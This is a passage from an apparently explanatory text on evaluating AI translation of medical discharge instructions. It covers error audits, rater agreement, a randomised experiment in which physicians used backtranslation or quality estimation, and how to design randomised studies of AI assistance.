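| Spanish, AI | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Spanish, professional | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Chinese, AI | 77 | 33 | 30 |
| Chinese, professional | 29 | 21 | 20 |
| Vietnamese, AI | 60 | 30 | 28 |
| Vietnamese, professional | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| Somali, AI | 136 | 34 | 33 |
| Somali, professional | 19 | 15 | 11 |

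The formula gives too high a count every time, but by only one to three leaflets for the AI translations. Some of that gap comes from the leaflets' unequal lengths, which ranged from 76 to 1,177 words. Treating errors as independent therefore seems an acceptable approximation for machine translation, though it slightly overestimates the risk. The professionals' errors were more concentrated, most clearly in Spanish.

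### Comparing with a professional

The professional translations also provide a baseline for judging the AI's error rate. Among the Chinese leaflets, 88% of the AI translations had impactful errors, compared with 59% of the professional ones. The AI was much worse, but part of its 88% reflects a strict cut-off and source texts that are hard for anyone to translate. An audit of the AI translations alone would not have shown this, and a reader might have assumed that the professional rate was close to zero.

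The same person graded both versions of each leaflet without knowing which was which, to keep the comparison fair. *Evaluating LingualAI*, a 2026 study of spoken interpretation, used a similar paired design with bilingual clinicians as blinded raters. Blinding can fail when one version sounds machine-written, and Martos and colleagues acknowledge that their graders may sometimes have guessed which version they were reading.

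They also set a non-inferiority margin of 0.2 points on the five-point scale, the largest shortfall they would accept before calling the AI worse. In Spanish, the AI's average severity score was 0.03 points below the professionals', with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 below to 0.09 above, so it counted as non-inferior. However, eight of the AI's leaflets contained an impactful error, compared with four of the professionals'. With so few leaflets, this difference could easily be due to chance, but the non-inferiority result does not rule out a real difference in impactful errors, because the test compared average scores.

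Newer audits of LLMs report lower rates of harm. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez and colleagues) compared ChatGPT-4 with Google Translate on emergency discharge instructions. Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. *Beyond translation* (Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy in Russian was about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google Translate, and that at most 6% of instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error.

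That 6% is a share of whole instruction sets, whereas the 2% and 8% from 2019 are shares of sentences. Khoong and colleagues' sets averaged six and a half sentences, so if errors occurred independently across sentences, their rates correspond to about 14% of sets in Spanish and 41% in Chinese. If the two teams used about the same standard for harm, machine translation had become considerably safer.

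An audit can also find no harmful errors. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified interpreters reviewed 100 leaflets translated by Claude Sonnet 3.5. Only one scored low enough to trigger a further review, and the reviewers then judged it acceptable. When an audit finds no errors in n leaflets, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, here 3%. The clean result for ChatGPT-4 in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* is much weaker evidence, because it rests on four leaflets in three languages. A tool that made a harmful error in one in five translations on average would still produce twelve clean ones about 7% of the time.

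### When raters disagree

All these rates depend on who does the rating. Suppose clinicians A and B independently grade the same 100 translated sentences.

| | B: harmful | B: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: harmful | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| A: harmless | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 8 | 92 | 100 |

They agree on 92 sentences, which sounds excellent. But each calls 92% of sentences harmless, so they would often agree even if they graded at random. The chance that both say "harmful" is 0.08 × 0.08, and the chance that both say "harmless" is 0.92 × 0.92, which add up to 0.853. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters actually fill:

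κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) ≈ 0.46

The low kappa reflects a real problem, because half the sentences that A considers harmful look harmless to B. The harm rate is 4% if the audit counts only sentences to which both raters object, and 12% if one objection is enough. The risk that a ten-sentence leaflet contains at least one harmful sentence is then 34% or 72%. Kappa also depends on how common harmful errors are. If half the sentences were harmful, the same 92% agreement would give a kappa of 0.84, so a low kappa in an audit of a good system does not necessarily mean that the raters were careless.

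For scores on a scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation instead, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts. Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, recruited 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers to rate translations in six languages without knowing their source. The translations came from ChatGPT-4o, professional linguists, or linguists who had corrected ChatGPT-4o's drafts. The correlation was between 0.50 and 0.61 for five languages and 0.77 for Armenian.

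The Armenian raters were not necessarily better, because raters agree more easily when the differences in quality are large. ChatGPT-4o's Armenian was poor, averaging 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, against 3.6 for the professionals and 3.9 for the corrected drafts. Raters find it hardest to agree on translations of similar quality, which is when a hospital choosing between two good tools most needs them to agree. Brewster and colleagues suggest that dialect, culture and the subjectivity of the scales may explain the disagreement. For example, the one low score in Carreras Tartak and colleagues' audit came from a reviewer who objected to *conmoción cerebral* as a translation of "concussion", although it is one of several accepted terms and usage varies by region.

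### Settling on a reference answer

Researchers need a single label for each item, particularly if they later mark other people's decisions as right or wrong. Khoong and colleagues let a third clinician break ties. Mehandru and colleagues' three physicians graded alone, then discussed their disagreements with the lead author until they had a final label for every sentence. Discussion can correct one physician's slip, but a confident colleague can also talk the others out of a sound objection, and readers can't tell from the final label that anyone objected. Publishing the original grades next to the agreed ones would let readers see which labels were contested.

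Another weakness is that panels often review only the outputs that someone has flagged. Carreras Tartak and colleagues sent low scores for review but not high ones. In Khoong and colleagues' audit, a second translator checked the English versions that clinicians had judged inaccurate, in case the first translator had introduced the error. Nobody did the same for the versions that seemed accurate, although a translator can also correct an error without noticing. This kind of review can remove false alarms but can't add missed errors, so it can only lower the error count. Also reviewing a random sample of the unflagged outputs would let researchers estimate how many errors the raters had missed.

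### How experts work as evaluators

Experts miss errors even in their own subject, but they can also catch errors that developers miss. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged an LLM's answers to questions about their own papers. In one case, a developer and an expert both noticed that an answer about testing a microphone array lacked detail, but only the expert saw that it had left out the main initial test and so got the order of events wrong.

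With three of the scientists, the team sorted the errors in 68 answers into 20 patterns, such as invented technical terms and fabricated citations. Ten other scientists then evaluated answers about their own papers. They noticed wrong or incomplete answers without prompting, and the list of patterns appeared to help them find subtler inventions and citation errors they had overlooked. No comparison group reread the answers without the list, so rereading may account for part of the improvement. Even so, auditors who ask only "is this accurate?" probably undercount errors.

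Fatigue is a further difficulty. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, describe a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers worked with the team for 12 weeks. The teaching experts tired of repetitive tasks and found it hard to write evaluation criteria, partly because they knew little about how LLMs work. The team eventually combined the experts' judgements with the developers' own and with scores from an LLM judge. Mixed scoring may be a sensible use of scarce time, but anyone who reports the result as an expert evaluation should say how many outputs an expert read.

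Even a careful audit doesn't show whether users would notice an error, because raters have the original and the translation side by side and are looking for errors. A parent would probably query "changes in poetry", but a patient wrongly told to keep taking the kidney medicine has no reason to ask. The chance of catching an error also depends on what help the physician has. Mehandru and colleagues' panel rated the Chinese version of one antibiotic instruction as a high clinical risk. Of the physicians who saw it translated back into English, 94% rightly withheld it from the patient, compared with just over half of those who saw an automatic quality estimate.

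## A randomised experiment with physicians using machine translation

Before their experiment with physicians, two members of the team worked on *Reliable and Safe Use of Machine Translation in Medical Settings* (Mehandru, Robertson and Salehi, 2022), an interview study of how clinicians cope when they and a patient share no language. The 20 physicians, surgeons, nurses and midwives interviewed, all in the United States, preferred professional interpreters but often lacked the time to call one. A family physician described waiting on hold for 15 minutes at six in the morning, then giving up and using Google Translate. Nineteen of the 20 used it to check words in a language they partly knew. Fewer relied on it for whole conversations, and some gave patients machine-translated discharge instructions. The clinicians wanted an interpreter when a patient had to give consent, partly because they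 expected nobody to defend them if Google Translate made a mistake.

To check that a patient had understood, the physicians used plain words, drew pictures, watched whether the patient reacted to bad news as expected, and asked the patient to explain the plan back. One obstetrician asked interpreters to repeat in English what they had just told the patient. All these checks need a patient or an interpreter in the room. A physician with only a translation program can still imitate the obstetrician's check by having the program translate its own output back into English (backtranslation).

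The clinicians also wanted a hospital board or medical society to endorse any translation tool, and such an endorsement usually implies a randomised trial. Mehandru and colleagues recommended trials that measure the effect on patients' health. The experiment that followed in 2023 instead measured whether physicians make the right decision about a translation, which is easier to observe.

### The design

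The experiment used the 28 Chinese translations that three bilingual physicians had graded for clinical risk. The English sentences came from six discharge instructions written at the University of California, San Francisco. The team chose complex sentences and words with several meanings, so errors were more common than in ordinary instructions. The bilingual physicians also judged whether each translation accurately conveyed the English, rating 15 adequate and 13 inadequate.

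Mehandru and colleagues then recruited a convenience sample of 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. Their specialties ranged from emergency medicine to psychiatry. About 90% saw patients with limited English at least every two weeks, and 31% used Google Translate for discharge instructions at least once a month.

In the first round, each physician saw all 28 sentences with their Chinese translations and no aid. For each sentence, physicians reported whether they would give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence in that decision from 1 to 5. In the second round, they judged the same sentences again with one of two randomly assigned aids, quality estimation for 30 physicians and backtranslation for 35.

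The physicians were instructed to disregard lawsuits and regulations, and to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the text with the patient. Under this assumption, withholding a translation harms the patient less than it often would in practice.

The physicians in the backtranslation group saw Google Translate's translation of the Chinese back into English. In one example, the original text for a patient was "you had a loss of consciousness after getting an IV placed", and the backtranslation was "you lose consciousness after the vein injection". The Chinese describes the loss of consciousness as already complete, so the backtranslation introduced the wrong tense. Backtranslation can also hide an error by correcting it, so the English looks fine even though the Chinese is wrong. For these two reasons, translation researchers have long advised against the method.

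The other group saw labels from COMET-QE, a quality estimator that needs no reference translation. Its raw scores run from −1 to 1 and are hard to interpret, so the team turned them into three labels. A score above 0.101 meant the translation was consistent with the source, a score between 0.072 and 0.101 meant it retained most of the meaning, and a lower score meant it preserved only some of the meaning. The team set these cut-offs using 125 sentences from simulated consultations, which one bilingual physician had judged for accuracy and possible harm. The middle band is only 0.029 wide, so a small change in score can move a sentence from the best label to the worst.

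### How good the estimator's labels were

This table compares the labels with the judgements of the three bilingual physicians.

| Estimator's label | Adequate | Inadequate | Insignificant risk | Mild | Moderate | High | Life-threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent with the source | 10 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Retains most of the meaning | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Preserves only some | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

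Nine translations carried a moderate or higher risk. The estimator rated two of them as consistent with the source and five as retaining most of the meaning. Only the other two got the label that clearly warns of a problem.

The labels still contain useful information. A physician who handed over only the translations labelled consistent would be right on 19 of the 28, giving 10 adequate ones and withholding 9 inadequate ones. A physician who handed over everything would be right on 15. The stricter physician would also withhold seven of the nine risky translations. A more lenient physician, who also accepted translations labelled as retaining "most" of the meaning, would be right on 17 but would withhold only two of the risky ones. The safety of the aid therefore depends heavily on how physicians interpret the middle label.

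### Confidence-weighted accuracy

The team wanted to measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting a translation when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Their main outcome was confidence-weighted accuracy, which for one physician is

CWA = (1/S) × Σ sᵢ × cᵢ/5

S is the number of sentences and cᵢ is the physician's confidence in decision i, from 1 to 5. The sign sᵢ is +1 if the decision was right and −1 if it was wrong. A decision counted as right if the physician gave the patient an adequate translation or withheld an inadequate one.

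Suppose a physician withholds an inadequate translation with confidence 4 and an adequate one with confidence 2. The first decision is right and contributes +4/5, while the second is wrong and contributes −2/5. The average is +0.2, which the paper multiplies by 100 to give a score of 20. If the two confidence ratings were swapped, the score would be −20, although accuracy is 50% in both cases. The measure is meant to penalise a confident mistake more than a hesitant one, which makes sense because a hesitant physician is more likely to look for help.

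However, it does not reward honest doubt. If a physician has probability p of being right and states confidence c, the expected score for that decision is

p × c/5 − (1 − p) × c/5 = (2p − 1) × c/5

Whenever p is above one half, the expected score is highest at c = 5. A physician who is right 60% of the time scores 12 by always stating a confidence of 3 and 20 by always stating 5, so the score can rise by eight points without any change in the physician's decisions. Confidence does sometimes rise for no good reason. In an earlier study that Mehandru and colleagues cite, backtranslation made people booking a hotel room in a foreign language much more confident in their translated messages, even though the messages were no better.

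### Which aid did better

| Group | Score without an aid | Score with the aid | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality estimation, 30 physicians | 11.2 | 19.6 | +8.4 |
| Backtranslation, 35 physicians | 7.9 | 8.6 | +0.7 |

The gain with quality estimation was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but the gain with backtranslation was not (p = 0.7). With their aids, the quality estimation group scored significantly higher than the backtranslation group (p < 0.001). It had already scored 3.3 points higher in the first round, before either group had an aid. Random assignment often produces a difference of this size in groups this small. Comparing each group's change between rounds removes this difference and leaves quality estimation with an advantage of 7.7 points. The paper reports the overall comparison only in the confidence-weighted form, so readers cannot tell how much of this advantage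 came from better decisions and how much from greater confidence.

The result was the opposite for dangerous translations. For six of the nine translations with at least a moderate risk, the paper gives the share of physicians who decided correctly.

| What the sentence was about | Clinical risk | Right with backtranslation | Right with quality estimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
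| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Not drinking or driving on an opioid painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Seizures and the drugs for them | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

The averages are 87% with backtranslation and 46% with quality estimation. Backtranslation was also ahead across all the risky sentences together.

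The estimator's labels explain at least part of this. The estimator gave the only life-threatening translation the worst label, and 80% of the physicians withheld it. It gave both high-risk translations the middle label, and only 37% and 53% of the physicians withheld them. Many physicians apparently took "most of the meaning" as good enough, although the missing part can be the dose. A backtranslation, by contrast, shows physicians a version of what the patient will read, so they can recognise a garbled prescription.

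Backtranslation did not always work. On an instruction to avoid ibuprofen, naproxen and aspirin, 31% of the physicians decided correctly with backtranslation and 23% with quality estimation. Backtranslation was also less helpful than quality estimation when the original translation was adequate. This is probably because translating the text back adds awkward phrases, which can make a physician distrust a good translation.

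### How the choice of outcome decides the winner

A hospital choosing between the two aids has to weigh the risk of giving a patient a dangerous translation against the risk of withholding a harmless one. The following calculation uses the average rates at which physicians judged dangerous translations correctly, 87% with backtranslation and 46% with quality estimation. For harmless translations, it uses invented rates of 60% and 80%. It assumes that eight in 100 sentences are dangerous, the rate that Khoong and colleagues found for Chinese in 2019.

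| Per 100 sentences | Backtranslation | Quality estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous translations given to patients | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Harmless translations withheld | 36.8 | 18.4 |
| Right decisions | 62.2 | 77.3 |

Quality estimation leads to clearly more right decisions than backtranslation, but it also lets through about four times as many dangerous translations. It results in 18.4 fewer needless refusals and 3.3 more dangerous errors, so backtranslation is the better choice if handing over a dangerous translation is more than 5.6 times as bad as withholding a harmless one (18.4 divided by 3.3). For a wrong antibiotic dose, most clinicians would probably set that ratio far above 5.6, especially if an interpreter has already explained the instructions. The ratio might be lower if the patient would otherwise go home with nothing.

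The share of dangerous translations in the test set also affects overall accuracy. In the experiment, nine of the 28 translations were dangerous, a much higher share than in the 2019 audit. With that share and the same invented and observed rates, the two aids would be almost equal, with physicians making the right decision about 69% of the time with each. If a team included even more dangerous translations, backtranslation would come out ahead on overall accuracy too. An overall score from a test set with so many dangerous translations therefore does not predict how often physicians would be right in everyday practice.

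### Weaknesses of the experiment

The round without an aid always came first and used the same sentences, so some of the change between rounds may come from practice or second thoughts. Physicians may also have stuck to their first answers, which would make both aids look less effective than they are. The tiny gain in the backtranslation group suggests that repetition alone did little, but backtranslation could have lowered the scores while practice raised them. A third group that judged the sentences twice without an aid would have measured the effect of repetition. The comparison between the two aids is more reliable, since both groups went through the same first round.

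A problem with the statistics may have made the evidence for quality estimation look weaker than it was. Each physician took part in both rounds, so the natural test measures each physician's change between rounds. With 30 and 35 physicians, that test has 29 and 34 degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of independent observations. The paper reports 58 and 68, the figures for comparing separate groups, which suggests that the team treated the two rounds as if different physicians had taken part in each. If physicians who did well in one round also tended to do well in the other, a within-physician test would have detected the gain more easily. For instance, with a correlation of 0.5 between rounds, the reported averages and spreads imply a test statistic of about 3.2 for quality estimation, instead of the published 2.1. Backtranslation would still show no significant gain.

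A more basic problem is how the study defined a right decision. The team told physicians to focus on patients' understanding as it affects clinical outcomes, but scored their decisions by whether the translation was adequate. At least four of the 13 inadequate translations carried only a mild or insignificant risk, since just nine of all 28 translations carried more. A physician who sensibly handed over a clumsy but harmless translation could therefore lose points. The team could have used its risk grades to define a second main outcome that counted withholding a harmless translation separately from releasing a dangerous one.

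The results for dangerous translations also rest on only nine sentences, three of them with a high or life-threatening risk. Recruiting more physicians would make the results for these sentences more precise but would not show whether they hold for others. If the estimator had happened to give both high-risk translations its worst label, quality estimation might have looked much safer. The experiment covered one language pair, one translation system and one estimator with one set of labels, and newer translation systems and estimators could change the result in either direction. The most cautious conclusion is that backtranslation exposed serious errors that this particular estimator failed to flag.

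Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two aids, which they did not test. The combination could reassure physicians when the label is good and still let them spot a garbled dose. It could also make them read the backtranslation less carefully once they have seen a label marking the meaning as consistent. After the experiment, physicians said they would most like a simple verdict on whether a translation is correct, an explanation of where the errors are, and error categories relevant to medicine.

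### Four kinds of feedback for lay users

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested two of these ideas: showing users where the errors are and explaining them in words. The participants were 73 US residents who spoke English and little or no Spanish. Each imagined reading official guidance on COVID-19 and deciding whether a Spanish translation was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual person to review it first. They judged each of 20 translations, half of them safe, first without help and then with one randomly assigned kind of feedback.

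The four kinds of feedback were:

- **Error highlights.** A quality estimator called xCOMET coloured the words in the Spanish text that it suspected were wrong, with different colours for minor, major and critical errors.
- **An explanation.** An LLM described the quality of the translation in one or two sentences.
- **Backtranslation.** Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English.
- **A question table.** An LLM wrote questions about the English text and answered each one twice, from the original and from the backtranslation. The table showed the answers side by side, in orange if they matched and in blue if they did not.

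The results below use the same confidence-weighted scale as the physician experiment.

| Feedback | Right decisions | Confidence-weighted accuracy | Switched from right to wrong | Stayed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 64.7% | 23.9 | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Explanation | 69.3% | 35.3 | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Backtranslation | 71.6% | 38.8 | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 76.5% | 48.8 | 7.8% | 15.3% |

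Every kind of feedback except the highlights significantly increased the number of correct decisions. The highlights appeared on Spanish words that the participants could not read, so participants could learn little about what was wrong even from an accurate highlight. The question table did best, although its lead over backtranslation in correct decisions was not statistically significant.

As in the physician experiment, the groups differed at the start. Before any feedback, the people assigned to the question table scored 28.2 on confidence-weighted accuracy, compared with 15.6 for those assigned to highlights. This difference accounts for about half of the final gap of 24.9 points, but the question table also produced the larger gain, 20.6 points against 8.3. Each group had about 18 people who made 20 decisions each, and most of the published standard errors are about what 360 independent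 decisions would give. But one person's decisions are correlated, because some people are more trusting than others, so the uncertainty is probably greater than those standard errors imply.

The last two columns of the table show why a single accuracy figure can be misleading. Explanations helped many people correct a mistake, but they also led more people to abandon a correct decision than any other feedback did. The participants could not tell this was happening. On average they rated the explanations 4.39 out of 5 for helpfulness, the same as backtranslation and the question table, so a developer who relied on user satisfaction would have had no reason to prefer one of the three.

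Backtranslation clearly improved the decisions of these lay users but barely changed the physicians' overall score. The difference probably has more to do with the translations than with the people. Ki and colleagues used seeded errors, which they made by deliberately altering reference translations, and selected examples on which five bilingual annotators largely agreed. If someone reverses the meaning of an otherwise good Spanish sentence, the reversal will usually be obvious when the sentence is translated back into English. The physicians saw a translation system's own errors, along with many awkward phrases that didn't matter. A study with seeded errors may therefore make backtranslation look more useful than it would be with everyday machine translation.

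In every group except the one with explanations, people did significantly better on translations that were safe to share than on unsafe ones. For the physicians, backtranslation was strongest on the dangerous translations. Medical training may have helped them, because a physician knows to stop at a strange phrase next to an antibiotic. The two studies differ in too many ways to establish this, but an experiment that gave the same sentences to physicians and lay people could test it directly.

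### Review by a qualified translator

The physicians in the experiment decided alone and were told to ignore regulations. Current US health care rules would seldom let them decide alone. *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, in the government's online collection of federal regulations (eCFR), requires health programmes covered by the rules to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex or technical language. Discharge instructions with drug doses would normally meet at least one of these conditions. A physician who knows no Chinese cannot do this review, even with the aids provided in the experiment.

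When the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed the requirement, it acknowledged that machine translation had improved. According to Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, the department justified human review by citing studies in which the error rates were too high for actual use. A federal court later struck down other parts of the 2024 rule, which HHS (2026) describes as provisions that had expanded the definition of sex discrimination. The requirement for human review was still in force in the text of 20 July 2026.

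Backtranslation and quality estimation therefore cannot legally replace a translator for most discharge instructions in US hospitals. They could still help with simple messages that the requirement doesn't cover, or in countries without such a rule. The requirement also raises the questions of how many dangerous errors professional reviewers catch and whether software can help them.

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, studied this with 42 professional translators, 24 of whom did the main editing task. These 24 corrected machine translations of biomedical abstracts and social media posts, half working from English into Italian and half from English into Dutch. The researchers sorted the translators by speed after a warm-up task, then randomly assigned one fast, one average and one slow translator in each language to each of four conditions. The first condition had no highlights.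 In the second, xCOMET highlighted suspected errors, as it had for the lay users. The third highlighted words the translation model had been uncertain about. The fourth highlighted words that at least two of three other professionals had changed, as a best case for what highlights could achieve.

None of the highlights made the translators consistently faster, and their effect on quality differed between the languages. Italian translators left an average of 79 major errors in a graded sample without highlights, and 38 with the best-case highlights, which were based on other professionals' edits. Dutch translators left 77 without highlights and 88 with the best-case ones. With three translators per condition in each language, personal habits could easily produce such differences. Without highlights, the Italian translators changed only 5% of the text, and the Dutch changed 14%.

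The team had also inserted 13 critical errors into the texts, for example by negating a statement or changing the order of numbers. Translators with highlights corrected 16% to 20% more of these than translators without them, or roughly two more errors each. Unlike the lay users, they could read the highlighted words and judge whether something was wrong. Yet most of them said afterwards that the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and some found them distracting. The translators apparently underestimated how much the highlights helped, whereas lay users had overestimated the help they got from explanations.

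The same result gives a rough idea of how reliable human review is. Translators can correct at most 100% of the seeded errors, so if highlights raised the number of corrections by at least 16%, the translators without highlights must have missed at least about one in seven. These were professionals who read both languages, but the texts were outside their specialist fields, and the editing program lacked the spellchecker and glossaries they normally use. A translator who specialises in medicine might miss fewer.

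## Design choices in a randomised study with professionals

To find out how many errors specialist medical translators miss, a research team would have to decide whom to recruit, what to compare them with and which errors to show them. Each decision can change the result, and a bad decision can make the result useless to the hospital that wanted it.

### Three kinds of validity

Construct validity is the extent to which a study's tool, tasks and measures match what the researchers want to draw conclusions about. Mehandru and colleagues weakened the construct validity of their experiment by scoring physicians on the adequacy of translations when the real concern was harm.

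Internal validity is the extent to which a study shows that the tool caused the difference between the groups. Random assignment is the main protection, but it is less effective if, for instance, half the control group secretly uses the tool too.

External validity is the extent to which the effect would also occur with other people, tasks, workplaces and versions of the tool. The physician experiment has weak external validity because it used 28 sentences in one language pair.

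*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, adds sound statistics and openness about methods to these requirements. It also warns that strength in one respect cannot make up for weakness in another. For example, perfect randomisation does not correct for measuring the wrong outcome.

Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges that researchers face in practice by interviewing 16 people who had run experiments on the effects of AI access. These experiments, which the paper calls "human uplift studies", covered fields from biosecurity to education and had a median of 110 participants.

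| Challenge | Validity at risk | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks cover only part of the real work | Construct | Shared task libraries, several measures of performance |
| AI is already part of ordinary work, so a control condition is hard to define | Construct | Standard control conditions for common settings |
| The right participants are expensive or impossible to recruit | External | Studies built into real rollouts |
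| Participants differ in their skill with AI | Internal, external | Measure the skill, balance the groups on it or train everyone |
| The model changes during the study | Construct, internal | Fixed model versions |
| Control participants use AI, or the groups share it | Internal | Monitoring, separating the groups, blocking websites |
| Participants' expectations of AI affect how they work | Internal, external | Graders and analysts who do not know the groups |
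| Companies or security rules keep the methods secret | External | Fuller reports for a restricted audience |
| Readers apply the results to later models and users | External | Common tasks and controls, so that studies can be compared |

Paskov and colleagues judge that the changing model is the only problem specific to LLMs. Researchers in other fields have met the other problems, although the usual remedies work less well for some of these. Six of the 16 studies concerned biology and only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so the list may leave out problems that are common in hospitals or law firms.

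### The decision and the participants

A hospital considering a tool that summarises the records of newly admitted patients needs to know whether its doctors would work faster with the summaries, and at least as safely as they do now. The tool's developer mainly needs to know where doctors go wrong, and twenty recorded sessions might be enough for that.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a trial of a protocol on volunteers and concludes that formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies, because regulators and designers do not currently face a yes-or-no decision and would learn more from a detailed account of how AI changes people's behaviour. This is good advice for the developer, but the hospital does face a yes-or-no decision, and an account of how twenty doctors used the summaries will not show whether errors become more common.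 The hospital could also collect recordings and interviews to explain any difference the experiment finds.

Researchers should also decide whether to study how well people use a model today or how well they would use it after a few years of practice. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people often confuse the two. A single session with newcomers cannot show how well practised users would do.

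The decision a study is meant to inform also determines who counts as an expert. If junior doctors admit most patients at night, the study needs junior doctors, and a panel of professors would give a misleading result. The right experts are often too expensive, and one interviewee recruited law students instead of practising lawyers for this reason.

Students can reasonably stand in for professionals when the task needs only skills they already have, or when the team is testing its instructions and software. They are a poor substitute when catching an error depends on experience. For example, if a summary of a patient with an irregular heartbeat leaves out a blood thinner, an experienced doctor expects such a drug and looks for it, while a student may not. Using students could overstate or understate the tool's benefit to doctors, because students may learn more from a correct summary but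 also catch fewer mistakes in a wrong one. A team can include some qualified doctors as a check, but detecting whether the tool's effect differs between the two groups takes roughly four times as many participants as detecting the effect itself.

How much a participant benefits from a model also depends on their skill with AI. An interviewee at an AI company expected a complete novice to gain little from a model that might help the same person considerably six months later. *Principles and Guidelines* therefore recommends measuring both professional expertise and experience with AI before assigning participants to groups. For studies with fewer than 500 people, it recommends randomising within blocks of similar participants. In the physician experiment, pairing people with similar first-round scores and splitting each pair at random would probably have removed most of the initial gap between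 the groups.

### What to assign at random

The team could assign the summaries to individual patients, to doctors, to whole wards or to periods of time.

| Unit | How it works | What it costs | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | Each doctor gets summaries for a random half of patients | Least, because each doctor serves as their own comparison | Habits learned with the tool carry over to the other patients |
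| Person | Half the doctors get summaries for all their patients | More participants, because doctors differ | Colleagues share summaries, or dissatisfied participants drop out |
| Cluster | Every doctor on a ward works in the same condition | Many wards | A few unusual wards can distort the result |
| Time period | A ward switches the tool on and off in randomly chosen weeks | Repeated disruption | Effects of one week last into the next |

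Assigning cases is attractive if using the tool doesn't change how doctors work without it, which is doubtful for summaries. A doctor who has seen the tool list patients' allergies may start to check for allergies without it, which would make the tool look less useful than it is. Another doctor may get out of practice at searching records, which would make the tool look more useful than it is.

People who share information should normally be in the same condition. If doctors on a ward share summaries with each other, assigning doctors individually will understate the tool's effect, so the team should assign whole wards. It must then analyse the results by ward, because treating 160 doctors on eight wards as 160 independent participants would make the result look more precise than it is.

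### The control condition when everyone uses AI

A control group can work without AI, with whatever its members normally use, or with a rival product. Comparing the tool with no AI measures how much it contributes, but fewer and fewer people work without AI. Comparing it with usual practice is closer to the decision a hospital faces. However, the meaning of that comparison changes as people's habits change, so the researchers have to record what the control group actually used.

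METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that it has become difficult to run a control condition without AI. In August 2025 it started an experiment with 57 experienced software developers. The developers proposed tasks from their own work, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI, and one participant completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation. It now regards the results as unreliable and likely to underestimate how much time AI saves.

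This bias can be large. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. With AI, six of them take nine hours each and four take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the developer withholds the four tasks on which AI helps most, the experiment measures a saving of only 10%.

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and fixed tasks that everyone has to do. It could also assign each developer to one condition for all tasks, but it expects that even more people would refuse and the results would be less precise. If the hospital used prepared cases chosen by the researchers, doctors could not withhold any of them, but doctors who dislike working without AI could still decline to take part.

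Participants may break the rules. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected more cheating in these studies than in drug trials, where the control group probably cannot get the drug. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, adds that participants may use commercial AI tools after hours. Even a control group restricted to web searches may be exposed to AI, because search engines now include it.

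The effect on the result is easy to calculate in a simple case. If the tool raises the share of right decisions by ten points for anyone who uses it, 90% of the tool group use it, and 30% of the control group use something equally good, the measured difference will be

(0.9 − 0.3) × 10 = 6 points

The main analysis should compare the groups as assigned (an intention-to-treat analysis). Dividing the six points by 0.6 gives the effect of using the tool, provided that assignment affects decisions only through use. But if the hospital's doctors already use chatbots, six points may be the more relevant figure, since that is what the hospital would gain by adding the tool. Some of the interviewees suggested removing control participants who break the rules. This is risky because those participants may have found the task hardest, and removing them undoes the balance created by random assignment.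 Restricting laptops and blocking websites is safer because it prevents participants from breaking the rules in the first place.

Apart from access to the AI, the two groups should work under the same conditions. *Principles and Guidelines* suggests giving the control group the same screen layout with the AI features disabled, so that the benefit of a better interface is not counted as an effect of the AI. It also notes that people who know they are in the control group may lose motivation, or try harder to prove that they can manage without AI.

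### Which cases to include

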